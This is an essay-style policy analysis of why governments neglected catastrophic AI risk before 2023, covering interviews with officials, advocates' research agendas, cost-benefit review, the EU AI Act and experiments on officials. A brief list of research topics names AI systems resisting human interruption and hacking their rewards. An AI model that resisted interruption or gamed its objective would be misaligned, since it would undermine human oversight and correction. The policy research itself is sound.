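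The interviewees mostly placed their hopes outside government, in codes of conduct, standards, research funders and investors. They did not bring up new public bodies, such as a commission for future generations, on their own. Some distrusted grand designs altogether. The UN health specialist said that turf battles would defeat any "lovely system", and people who dealt with specific problems generally preferred to expand what already existed. That preference would be a reason to oppose a new AI licensing agency, but not a bigger research budget.

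Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of these views were. Even a random sample of 16 would have a 19 percent chance of including nobody who held a view shared by a tenth of officials. This sample was not random, and it included trusted contacts, who may think alike. At least one interviewee had worked to alert decision-makers to the dangers of general AI, and Nathan and Hyams want better governance of catastrophic risk. Officials who found the subject ridiculous had little reason to spend an hour discussing it, so the interviews probably understate outright hostility.

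### British civil servants on "concrete imminent risk"

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon interviewed a dozen current and former British civil servants, mostly before Covid-19, about how government prepares for disasters. Hilton reported their findings to the House of Lords committee on extreme risks in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. Some of the civil servants had worried that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could be very clear about "a concrete imminent risk".

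That is direct testimony for the evidence norm, under which a danger had to be both concrete and imminent. Before 2023, AI catastrophe was not concrete, and most officials did not think it was imminent. A test that showed a model helping to make a weapon would have made the danger more concrete, but a minister could still have said there was plenty of time.

Hilton's account of pandemic planning weakens the claim that officials simply lacked evidence. The civil servants thought the government's low 2017 estimate for new infectious diseases was reasonable given what was known at the time. Yet researchers had already warned, in publications and in surveys of academics, that diseases other than influenza could kill millions. Hilton attributes this to the national risk assessment relying too much on recent events of a similar kind. Officials added volcanic ash to the assessment in 2012, after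 eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was likely. Research papers about AI would have faced the same difficulty, because there was no recent event to support them.

Missing policy instruments may also have affected how dangerous a risk looked. Hilton suspected that officials chose worst-case scenarios based partly on what government could be expected to prepare for. For influenza, the worst case was one "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If officials did this generally, a danger nobody could plan for would tend to look smaller on paper, giving ministers even less reason to develop a plan.

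Interviewees also pointed to politics. They said departments might have exaggerated or played down particular risks to change their priority, and that short-term political thinking discouraged thorough work on distant ones. But British officials could plan for the distant future when conditions were right. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which can adapt to different rates of sea-level rise. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, but the planners knew what they were protecting and could build flood defences.

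Hilton was an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and had worked with Baylon on the original paper while campaigning for the committee that was now taking evidence, so he had a reason to report remarks that made reform look necessary. He also reports the most important remark second-hand, does not say how many interviewees agreed with it, and asked about disasters in general, not AI. The remark deserves some weight mainly because Nathan and Hyams heard much the same thing from a different and more international group.

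### What advocates asked the White House to fund

An official looking for something achievable to do about AI would have found mostly research proposals. MIRI reproduces the four "shovel ready" topics that the Future of Humanity Institute sent to the White House in 2016:

- **Scalable oversight:** how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can give it little or no feedback.
- **Interruptibility:** how to remove a system's incentive to stop people from interrupting it.
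- **Reward hacking:** how to prevent a system from following the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
- **Value learning:** how a system could work out what people want without direct instructions, even when people are not fully rational.

"Shovel ready" was a fair description of these as research projects. The institute had already worked with Google DeepMind on interruptibility, for example. But a rule that AI systems must not resist interruption would have been useless until somebody knew how to build such a system and check that a company had done so.

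Research funding had unusually broad support. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told the White House that public money could help researchers start early on aligning AI with human values, instead of reacting to serious problems afterwards. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which dismissed fears of rogue AI, suggested government support for basic research into safety and bias in a response that the Office of Science and Technology Policy published. X, a sister company of Google, wanted regulators to develop more technical expertise in the industries they regulate.

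In the same collection, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, set out a strict version of the evidence norm. It wanted regulators to prove market abuse or failure by documenting actual harm to consumers, explain why existing law was inadequate, and show that the benefits of a new rule outweighed its costs. A rule against an AI catastrophe could not meet the first requirement until a catastrophe had happened. But the test applied to regulation, so an official who fully accepted it could still have funded research on interruptibility.

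### Dafoe's research agenda

Advocates knew that they lacked policies to recommend. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, describes a project, with a recommended grant of $1.5 million, to create a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, later said that almost a dozen people there were working on the problem. The centre's annual report, GovAI (2018), described the field as "in its infancy".

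Dafoe wrote in *AI Governance* (2018) that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance, but scholars were paying the subject negligible attention. If so, some officials were interested before any workable proposal existed, as the claim about missing instruments would predict. Dafoe was arguing for more research in his own field, so he had a reason to emphasise the demand for guidance.

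Dafoe offered those leaders three groups of questions. The first concerned the technology and how fast it might improve. The second concerned the politics between companies, governments and the public, including the danger of an international race. The third concerned the institutions that people would build if they could cooperate. He compared the whole task to building a city, which requires knowledge of materials such as steel, an understanding of what developers and residents want, and a good master plan.

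Some of his questions showed why regulation was difficult. He asked to what extent outsiders would be able to observe whether an AI system was safe. An inspector cannot enforce a safety standard that only the developer can check, and in 2018 perhaps even the developer could not check it.

Dafoe deliberately gave no strong advice about which research should come first. He thought the field needed many kinds of research and that people should specialise in what suited them. This was sensible advice for scholars entering a new subject, but a minister asking for guidance would have received a long list of unanswered questions.

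### Open Philanthropy's missing list of goals

Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced the same problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, explained his approach in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which opens with an example of what he hoped to achieve.

When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Two American foundations paid for a study of how to keep them secure. Ash Carter, who helped write the study, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed with their staff to draft a law. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus with other senators in three or four weeks. The programme they created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013.

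The story shows how quickly legislators can act when an advocate brings a proposal they can turn into law. The proposal may not have been decisive, because the danger was obvious and the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme. Muehlhauser did not claim that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons, but he could not have handed a senator an equivalent bill for AI. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, meaning achievable steps that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely.

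The difficulty was that a measure might do harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might raise economic growth and so make politics less hostile, but it might also leave too little time to make the technology safe.

People who were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe also worried about foreign competition, so an official's mention of it isn't enough to show an ideological motive. An official could oppose regulation by one country because of national rivalry, the risk of catastrophe, or both.

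Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly to affect AI governance. Of these, 22 were almost entirely for that purpose, and 14 of the 22 were made in 2020. Recipients included universities and Washington think tanks. Muehlhauser praised the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional and executive branch staff, which Open Philanthropy had funded. So there was money for developing and explaining policy, but much of it came too late to produce many tested proposals by 2022.

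In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm, after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. He mainly advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for a later period, when the important decisions would come.

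Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks. Only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and very few of them had the skills for AI policy. The field did not know which goals to pursue. It was also hard to design research on that question for people who did not share the long-term perspective. He did not complain that ministers refused to listen, though he was writing about how to spend money and so had less reason to discuss political resistance. His account still makes it difficult to blame officials for rejecting a programme that advocates had not agreed on.

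In a footnote, Muehlhauser listed 17 possible layers of protection for projects developing powerful AI, including background checks on staff, secure hardware for trained models, whistleblowing policies and automatic fail-safes. A government could have encouraged some of these or made them conditions of a public contract, but people in the field were not confident enough in any combination of them to tell governments to adopt it.

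### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal to measure AI

The proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was much closer to what officials said they wanted. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that governments lacked good information about AI and relied on slow, occasional meetings with experts. They wanted public officials to measure the abilities and effects of AI systems often enough to notice changes.

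Governments already knew how to do some of this. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked across groups of people. It published about 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. Governments could have used the same approach to track language models, robots or software that attacks computer networks. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested monitoring where developers used large amounts of computing power, an idea that later became central to AI regulation.

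They recommended starting with small pilot projects that met an existing policy need. One would record cases of harm from AI across a country, as the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, had begun to do with its incident database in 2020. Another would track who controlled the skilled people, data and computing power behind AI progress, so that policymakers would know whom to regulate and where to intervene. Officials who lacked a policy instrument could therefore have used monitoring to help find one.

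Several of the pilot projects concerned bias, jobs or national competitiveness, and none mentioned extinction or loss of control. This made the proposal easier for an ordinary department to accept. But a government could adopt most of it and learn how competitive its universities were without learning much about catastrophic risk.

The proposal was also modest in the access it sought. Whittlestone and Clark imagined that officials would test products anyone could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. A government that relied on such tests might discover a dangerous ability only after the product was on sale. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends much more, including whistleblower protection and mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It warns that without this information, a company could train and release a catastrophically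 dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It also acknowledges that tests often miss important abilities, so the measuring tools available in 2021 would have been even less reliable as a warning system.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored their advice, surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected industry to fund its own measurements and design them around commercial interests.

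### The instruments available before 2022

One reader of Muehlhauser's 2021 essay objected that useful goals were already easy to find. The reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, suggested the goal of ensuring that the people in charge of AI policy would be well equipped to make good decisions when needed. That goal led to specific policy proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility when the armed forces buy AI, and expert-led regulation focused on outcomes.

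Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even on goals of this kind. He said that people sometimes objected that the goals would not be very important or decisive, rather than that they would do harm. That is a reasonable concern for a funder with other uses for its money. Open Philanthropy had traditionally looked for grants with benefits around 100 times their cost, and by 2021 it was looking for closer to 1,000 times, although it was still working out a separate threshold for long-term risks. A government department usually needs to show only that benefits exceed costs, so a measure could be too weak for Open Philanthropy and still be well worth a government's money.

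On this narrower question, the reader had the better argument. At least four cheap instruments were available before 2022:

| Instrument | Who had suggested it | Government use before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for safety research | Future of Humanity Institute, US Chamber of Commerce and others | The US military research agency DARPA funded work on explainable and reliable AI, but not mainly to prevent loss of control |
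| Monitoring AI progress | White House report of 2016, Whittlestone and Clark | The United States gave a subcommittee this job in 2016, but governments still had no systematic measurements in 2021 |
| Incident reporting | Whittlestone and Clark | The United States required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems from 2021, while the general incident database was private |
| Expert staff | X, the reader who replied to Muehlhauser | Britain had a small Office for AI, and the US standards institute had staff who could test face recognition |

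American monitoring of AI is the clearest case of a policy instrument that formally existed. In May 2016, the White House's science council, the NSTC, set up a subcommittee whose duties included monitoring AI across industry, research and government. President Obama supported the general idea, telling *Wired* in an interview that MIRI quotes that he saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. But he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and he expected that future generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Five years later, Whittlestone and Clark found that governments still did not systematically use measurements to govern AI.

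The US road safety agency could easily require crash reports for automated vehicles because it already had power over car makers, crashes are simple to define, and some had killed people. No agency had similar authority over general-purpose AI. A government could have started a voluntary reporting scheme or its own incident database without new powers, but it would have had to decide what counted as an incident before any catastrophe had occurred.

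The interviews suggest that these instruments went largely unused against catastrophic risk because busy officials neglected a distant danger that had no department of its own. Cost does not explain it, since by the earlier break-even calculation a tiny reduction in risk would have justified funding a small monitoring team. A lack of proof is not a good explanation either, because a monitoring team's job is to find out more. The Chamber of Commerce's support for safety research makes deliberate obstruction by friends of industry a little less likely, although a lobby gives up nothing by praising research in a consultation.

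In 2021, officials still had no workable definition of a dangerous system on which to base restrictions on developers, and the people most worried about catastrophe disagreed about whether such restrictions would make the world safer.

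## The case for ideology: policy language, comparisons between governments and experiments

The case that ideology caused the inaction starts from the fact that governments were already spending heavily on AI before 2023, based on forecasts about growth and national power that nobody could check. Officials demanded proof mainly from people who wanted to restrain the technology, using a cost-benefit procedure that an American president had imposed to reduce regulation. On this account, the evidence rules and the missing instruments were real, but beliefs about markets and rivalry produced both.

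Researchers can check parts of the case for ideology by examining how governments wrote about AI, what proof they wanted before they paid to promote it, how a government more willing to regulate acted, and how officials interpret evidence that conflicts with their beliefs.

### The language of national AI strategies

Shared pictures of the future can influence what governments fund and regulate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes this idea from the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff and argues that stories about AI's risks constrain government decisions. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for such pictures in 14 strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They read each document closely, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes formed a story.

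All four governments gave nearly the same account, in which AI was inevitable, rival countries were already pursuing it, and a nation that hesitated would lose prosperity and security. A German strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense expected that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that it was somewhat inconsistent for leaders to describe the technology as unstoppable and then offer to steer it.

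The governments disagreed about what AI was for. German officials emphasised manufacturing, and President Macron spoke of human flourishing. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to American industry. The Chinese government hoped for systems that would detect changes in public mood and help keep order.

This supports one part of the ideological explanation. Political systems that agree on little else shared a belief in the AI race, and that belief leaves almost no room for a policy of slowing down. The documents also show that officials had no general objection to speculation. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that AI could create "new industries we can't yet imagine". An evidence norm that excluded warnings about catastrophe would also have excluded this hope if officials had applied it evenly.

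*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, found a more balanced picture in 49 EU and US documents from 2016 to 2018. Most called for the state both to promote AI and to guarantee protection against its dangers, and many raised concerns about the power of a few large companies. The team's related chapter, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists revolution, the global race and the balancing of benefits and risks as common themes. However, the collection includes documents from consultancies, campaigners and think tanks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Mercatus Center, as well as from governments, so it is not a sample of official opinion.

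Neither study can show that language caused policy. A national AI strategy is partly an advertisement, so it would sound enthusiastic even if the officials who wrote it had private doubts. Ulnicane and colleagues say they studied rhetoric, and recommend comparing it with what policymakers do. The similarities may also exaggerate how many governments reached the same view independently. According to several documents, their authors had reviewed other countries' plans, and officials discussed AI at the same international forums.

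The scholars who criticised this enthusiasm did not want more attention to catastrophe either. Bareis and Katzenbach mention the supposedly imminent arrival of general AI as an example of a myth, and Ulnicane and colleagues call the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk alarmist. Some critics of the technology industry saw fear of superintelligence as part of the same hype as the promises of growth. Faith in markets can't explain these critics' lack of interest in catastrophic risk.

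Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, comes closer to separating the two explanations. He recorded the problems and solutions in 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had selected. Officials paid a lot of attention to ethics when they described their overall purpose, but much less when they made specific proposals. Privacy, transparency and trust received more attention than fairness or inequality, but officials often defended even those three as ways to persuade consumers to adopt AI.

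Schiff thinks that agencies interpreted broad commitments through their usual habits and tools. He also suggests that some ethical proposals failed because nobody had a technically feasible solution, and others because they conflicted with accepted values. The first reason is the claim about missing policy instruments, and the second is the ideological explanation. His analysis cannot measure how much each contributed. But it shows that proposals had a better chance when the concern seemed to have a technical fix, even in a government whose main aim was innovation, and catastrophic AI risk had no such fix.

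### The politics of cost-benefit review

The rules about proof may themselves be ideological. In February 1981, four weeks after taking office, President Reagan told agencies in Executive Order 12291 not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. An agency had to pass this test before issuing a major rule, but not before deciding to do nothing. Reagan had the Office of Management and Budget review the agencies' analyses, and the first purpose he listed for the order was to reduce the burden of regulation.

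The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticised cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that putting a price on life and health presents a moral choice as a calculation, and that discounting makes harm to later generations look trivial. They also argued that decisions tend to leave out benefits that have no number but include costs, which companies can estimate and may exaggerate. Nathan and Hyams cite research describing a similar habit among science policymakers, who turn choices about values into technical questions and so avoid responsibility for them.

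In a 2005 article, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey asked what cost-benefit analysis would have recommended for some successful past regulations. One example was lead in petrol. In 1985 the Reagan administration used cost-benefit analysis to justify removing most of the remaining lead, and supporters of the method often cite this as a triumph. But the government had begun to reduce lead in the 1970s, when the evidence was much weaker. Part of the later evidence was that lead in people's blood had fallen as lead in petrol was reduced, which researchers could observe only because the government had already acted.

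The argument applies well to a reporting duty for AI developers, but less well to a ban, because a government that stopped a technology before anyone built it might never learn whether the danger was real.

Defenders of cost-benefit review can reply that both parties kept it. President Carter had already required economic analysis of major rules in 1978. President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with one that required benefits to "justify" costs and agencies to consider benefits they could not quantify. President Obama reaffirmed Clinton's order in 2011 and let agencies consider fairness and human dignity.

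Democratic administrations also used the procedure to defend expensive rules. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power stations, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. It estimated the benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, almost all from reducing fine particles, which the same equipment would remove. The agency could put a value on only $4 million to $6 million of the benefits from reducing mercury.

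The history therefore gives limited support to the ideological explanation. Reagan's motives do not show what the procedure did 35 years later, when an administration willing to regulate had been using it for most of a decade. But the mercury rule shows that Ackerman and Heinzerling were right about benefits that are hard to measure. The rule passed easily because it happened to reduce another pollutant with well-known effects. A rule against catastrophic AI risk would have needed a similar side benefit, such as fewer frauds or accidents, to do well under the procedure.

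### The proof required for spending on AI

Officials did not hold public spending to promote AI to the standard of proof they set for regulation. Britain's AI Sector Deal of April 2018 was a package of support worth up to £950 million. It followed a 2017 review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, who cited an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035. The estimate came from Accenture, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI.

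Taken at face value, that figure means the deal would pay for itself if it produced about one part in 660 of the gain. But the £630 billion was the value of AI to the whole economy, and companies were going to adopt AI anyway. Officials had no estimate of what the deal itself would add, just as they would have had none for a rule against catastrophe. They would still have had to make a business case to the Treasury, but governments rarely publish these, so outsiders cannot tell how hard anyone pressed them for that estimate.

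The American government used a different test. In August 2020 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture announced seven AI research institutes, at a cost of $140 million over five years. The foundation chooses projects by asking panels of scientists to judge each proposal's intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. Nobody has to show that, in monetary terms, the benefits exceed the costs.

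The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and spending programmes, did publish appraisals. In 2018 it proposed to spend €2.5 billion on AI through a new programme, Digital Europe, and attached an impact assessment. For Horizon Europe, a research programme proposed at the same time, its economists used models of the whole economy to estimate that each euro might return up to €11 over 25 years. Plans to promote AI therefore had to pass an official appraisal, but a forecast was enough.

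Some of this difference is reasonable. A failed grant loses a known amount of money that a legislature agreed to spend, whereas a bad regulation imposes possibly unlimited costs on people who never agreed to pay them. A fair-minded official could therefore ask for more proof before restricting a company than before funding a laboratory.

But under the lower standard, panels could also have funded safety research without proof that a catastrophe was likely. A panel that could fund an institute for AI in agriculture could have funded one on how to keep control of very capable systems. Spending so little of the research money on preventing catastrophe was a choice of priorities, which favours the weak form of the ideological explanation. The low spending may also reflect a shortage of proposals, because very few scientists worked on the problem before 2020.

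### The European Union

The EU is a good test of a purely ideological account, because it was willing to regulate and had a legal principle that seems well suited to speculative risks. Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, the EU has had to base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof does not justify delaying action against serious harm. The Commission said in 2000 that the principle also covered human, animal and plant health. If attitudes to regulation decided how governments treated catastrophic AI risk, the EU should have been the first to act.

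In a draft report on robotics in May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's control over its own destiny, and even its survival. The resolution that Parliament adopted in February 2017 mentioned only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

The Commission then appointed a group of 52 experts, who published ethics guidelines in April 2019. They gave longer-term concerns one short paragraph, which recommended regular assessments because the possible impact was high and the future uncertain. In a footnote they mentioned general AI and superintelligence, and added that many people thought these unrealistic. The group gave the subject this little space even though one member, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had helped to found two organisations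 concerned with existential risk and could make the case for worrying about catastrophe.

Industry influence is one possible reason. Ulnicane and colleagues note that company representatives largely dominated the group, and that critics accused it of "ethics washing", or talking about ethics to delay binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, made this accusation in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had helped write a list of "red lines" that Europe should never cross, including the use of AI that people could no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and others then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". This is one member's account, but it is a rare first-hand report of people weakening a text about loss of control for reasons unrelated to evidence.

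In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law. It would have banned a few practices, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. Most of these duties depended on a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model had no single intended purpose, so its developer could avoid them however powerful the model was.

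The Commission could add other high-risk uses later, but only within the same eight areas. It would have to consider, among other things, how far a use had already caused harm or significant concern, as shown by reports or documented allegations. Documented concern could count, so this was not a strict evidence norm. But it still directed attention to systems already in use, and its drafters favoured regulation.

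The impact assessment had the same limits. Officials compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, and several versions of a general law, but none of the options singled out the most capable systems. They estimated that for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checks another €3,000 to €7,500, together about 5 to 9 percent of the price. They described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights mostly in words. The Commission's own review board rejected the first version and approved a revised one in March 2021.

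The EU was therefore prepared to regulate without putting a money value on the benefits, but it concentrated on harms for which it had examples. The precautionary principle did not require it to do more. Under the Commission's 2000 guidance, officials can use the principle only after identifying potentially dangerous effects and evaluating them scientifically as far as possible, and they should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The principle lowers the standard of proof without removing it, and in 2021 experts still disagreed about whether the danger from advanced AI was real.

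Supporters of the ideological explanation can reply that the EU wanted to compete too. In 2018 the Commission called for public and private investment in AI to reach more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The French and German strategies describe AI development as a race, as the American ones do. If all these governments feared falling behind, a shared ideology could explain why they all neglected catastrophic risk.

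This is true, but it doesn't explain which AI systems the EU chose to regulate. The Commission proposed costly rules for European companies that sold hiring software despite its fear of falling behind. In 2021 a few duties for developers of the largest models would have affected mostly American and Chinese companies, so worry about competition gave the Commission little reason to omit those duties. A lack of evidence and of a suitable policy instrument explains the omission better. The Commission had adapted its proposal from product safety law, which regulates products according to their intended use, and it had no accepted way to define a model that was dangerous because it could do many things.

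The EU's behaviour fits the weak form of the ideological explanation in one respect. The EU was more comfortable with regulation, and it accepted less proof and acted sooner, though only against present uses of AI.

### Experiments on officials and politicians

Experiments, unlike documents, can show whether beliefs change how officials read evidence. For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They adapted a test by the American legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people read a small table of results and say which conclusion it supports.

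In Kahan's version of the table, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, so the results are evidence against the cream. The table is designed to mislead readers in a hurry, who may see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works.

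Banuri and colleagues gave some staff a table about a skin cream. They gave the rest the same numbers, labelled as the effect of raising the minimum wage on the incomes of the poorest 40 percent. They also randomly varied which conclusion the numbers supported.

| What the correct reading showed | Correct answers, skin cream | Correct answers, minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| A good outcome (rash improves, incomes rise) | 58 percent | 41 percent |
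| A bad outcome (rash worsens, incomes fall) | 72 percent | 48 percent |
| Both versions together | 65 percent | 45 percent |

These professionals did worse than chance on the minimum wage table. Their mistakes also varied with their politics. Later in the survey, they placed themselves on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (there should be larger income differences as an incentive). When the data showed that a minimum wage hurt the poor, staff at 1 were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than staff in the middle. When the data showed that it helped, staff at 10 were 7.2 points less likely to do so. Political views made no detectable difference to how people read the skin cream table.

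Ideology has an effect, but it is smaller than the 20-point gap between the two subjects. The minimum-wage question was also more abstract, which may have caused some mistakes. Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, cautioned that the results do not mean the organisations are biased, only that using evidence is hard. He was the British department's chief economist at the time, so he had some reason to be tactful.

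In a second test, on risk, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The share choosing the gamble was 22 percent when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 65 percent when the same outcomes were described as deaths. This may be relevant to the language of the AI strategies, because an official who thinks of caution as a loss of national leadership might accept a gamble they would refuse if the choice were about keeping what the country already has. However, the experiment gave people exact probabilities, which nobody had for AI.

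Discussion may help with some of these errors. At a retreat for the department's economists, 81 people answered the questions alone in the morning and then in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table question rose by 12 percent, though some of that may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not change the effect of describing outcomes as losses.

Elected politicians seem to behave similarly. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, reports experiments in which 954 Danish local politicians read figures on people's satisfaction with different providers of a service. When the labels showed which provider was public and which was private, the politicians tended to misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation. Giving them more evidence made this effect stronger, though Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite.

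That result weakens the hope that better tests of AI systems will lead to action without a change in politics. But privatisation is an old debate, and Danish politicians had firm opinions on it. Few politicians had firm opinions on catastrophic AI risk before 2023, and people with weaker opinions may have less reason to misread the evidence.

In an American experiment that dealt with AI directly, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some contained a story, some expert information, and the rest only introduced the think tank. Half of the messages presented AI as a matter of technological competition and half as a matter of ethics. One story was about competition with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police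 wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

Schiff and Schiff then measured who clicked on the links or signed up for an online seminar in December 2021. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the plain introduction, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 3 in 100 offices had responded to the introduction, about 4 in 100 would have responded to a story. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition in both parties.

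If a lack of expert information had been the main obstacle, expert information should have attracted more interest than a story did. The result also doesn't fit the idea that politicians listened only when AI was a matter of economic rivalry, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that public discussion of AI drew the attention of Congress only when it concerned the economy. However, a legislator may open an email about a wrongful arrest without planning to act on it. None of the messages was about catastrophe. The Williams case also involved harm that had already happened to a named person, and advocates worried about extinction had no such story.

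Information can sometimes change what legislators do as well as what they read. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four at random, then compared the positions of legislators who had heard a briefing on a bill with those of legislators who had not. The bills had already been drafted, and under Kingdon's theory that is when information should matter most.

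After their email experiment, Schiff and Schiff invited the same legislators to complete a survey, and 129 did. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats regarded AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. But the parties disagreed about what to do. Formal regulation was favored by 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more expertise in AI.

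Fewer than 2 percent of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Still, their answers suggest that ideology influenced politicians' choice of policy instrument more than whether they were worried. More evidence of danger would not have settled a disagreement about policy instruments.

Demands for evidence also came from more than one side. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on the algorithms that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers opposed it, calling biased algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and the unfairness of cash bail a real one. The American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business if courts relied on algorithms instead of bail, strongly supported the bill.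 The bill's sponsor dropped the requirement to show that the algorithms were free from bias but kept the requirement to open them to public inspection. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

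## Comparison with other hazards: asteroids, engineered viruses, gene splicing and nanotechnology

Governments had faced other hazards without a past catastrophe to point to. The American government has looked for dangerous asteroids since the 1990s, though no asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. In 1976 it restricted gene splicing, which had hurt nobody, and in 2014 it stopped funding some experiments on viruses. British scientific advisers considered self-replicating machines in 2004 and recommended no action. If governments never acted without past harm or a known probability, they would have done nothing in most of these cases, as with AI.

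### Asteroids

In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years, and NASA took 12, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of the objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020.

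The largest impact of modern times, over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest and killed few people, if any. But astronomers could estimate how often impacts happen. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council put the average interval at about 700,000 years for kilometre-wide objects (about a 1 in 7,000 chance per century) and 30,000 years for 140-metre ones (about 1 in 300).

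Searching for asteroids lowers the estimated probability of an impact even before anyone builds a spacecraft to deflect one. If astronomers track 90 percent of kilometre-wide asteroids and find that none of them will hit Earth this century, the remaining chance of such an impact falls to about 1 in 70,000. An official proposing a telescope could therefore calculate how much it would reduce the risk.

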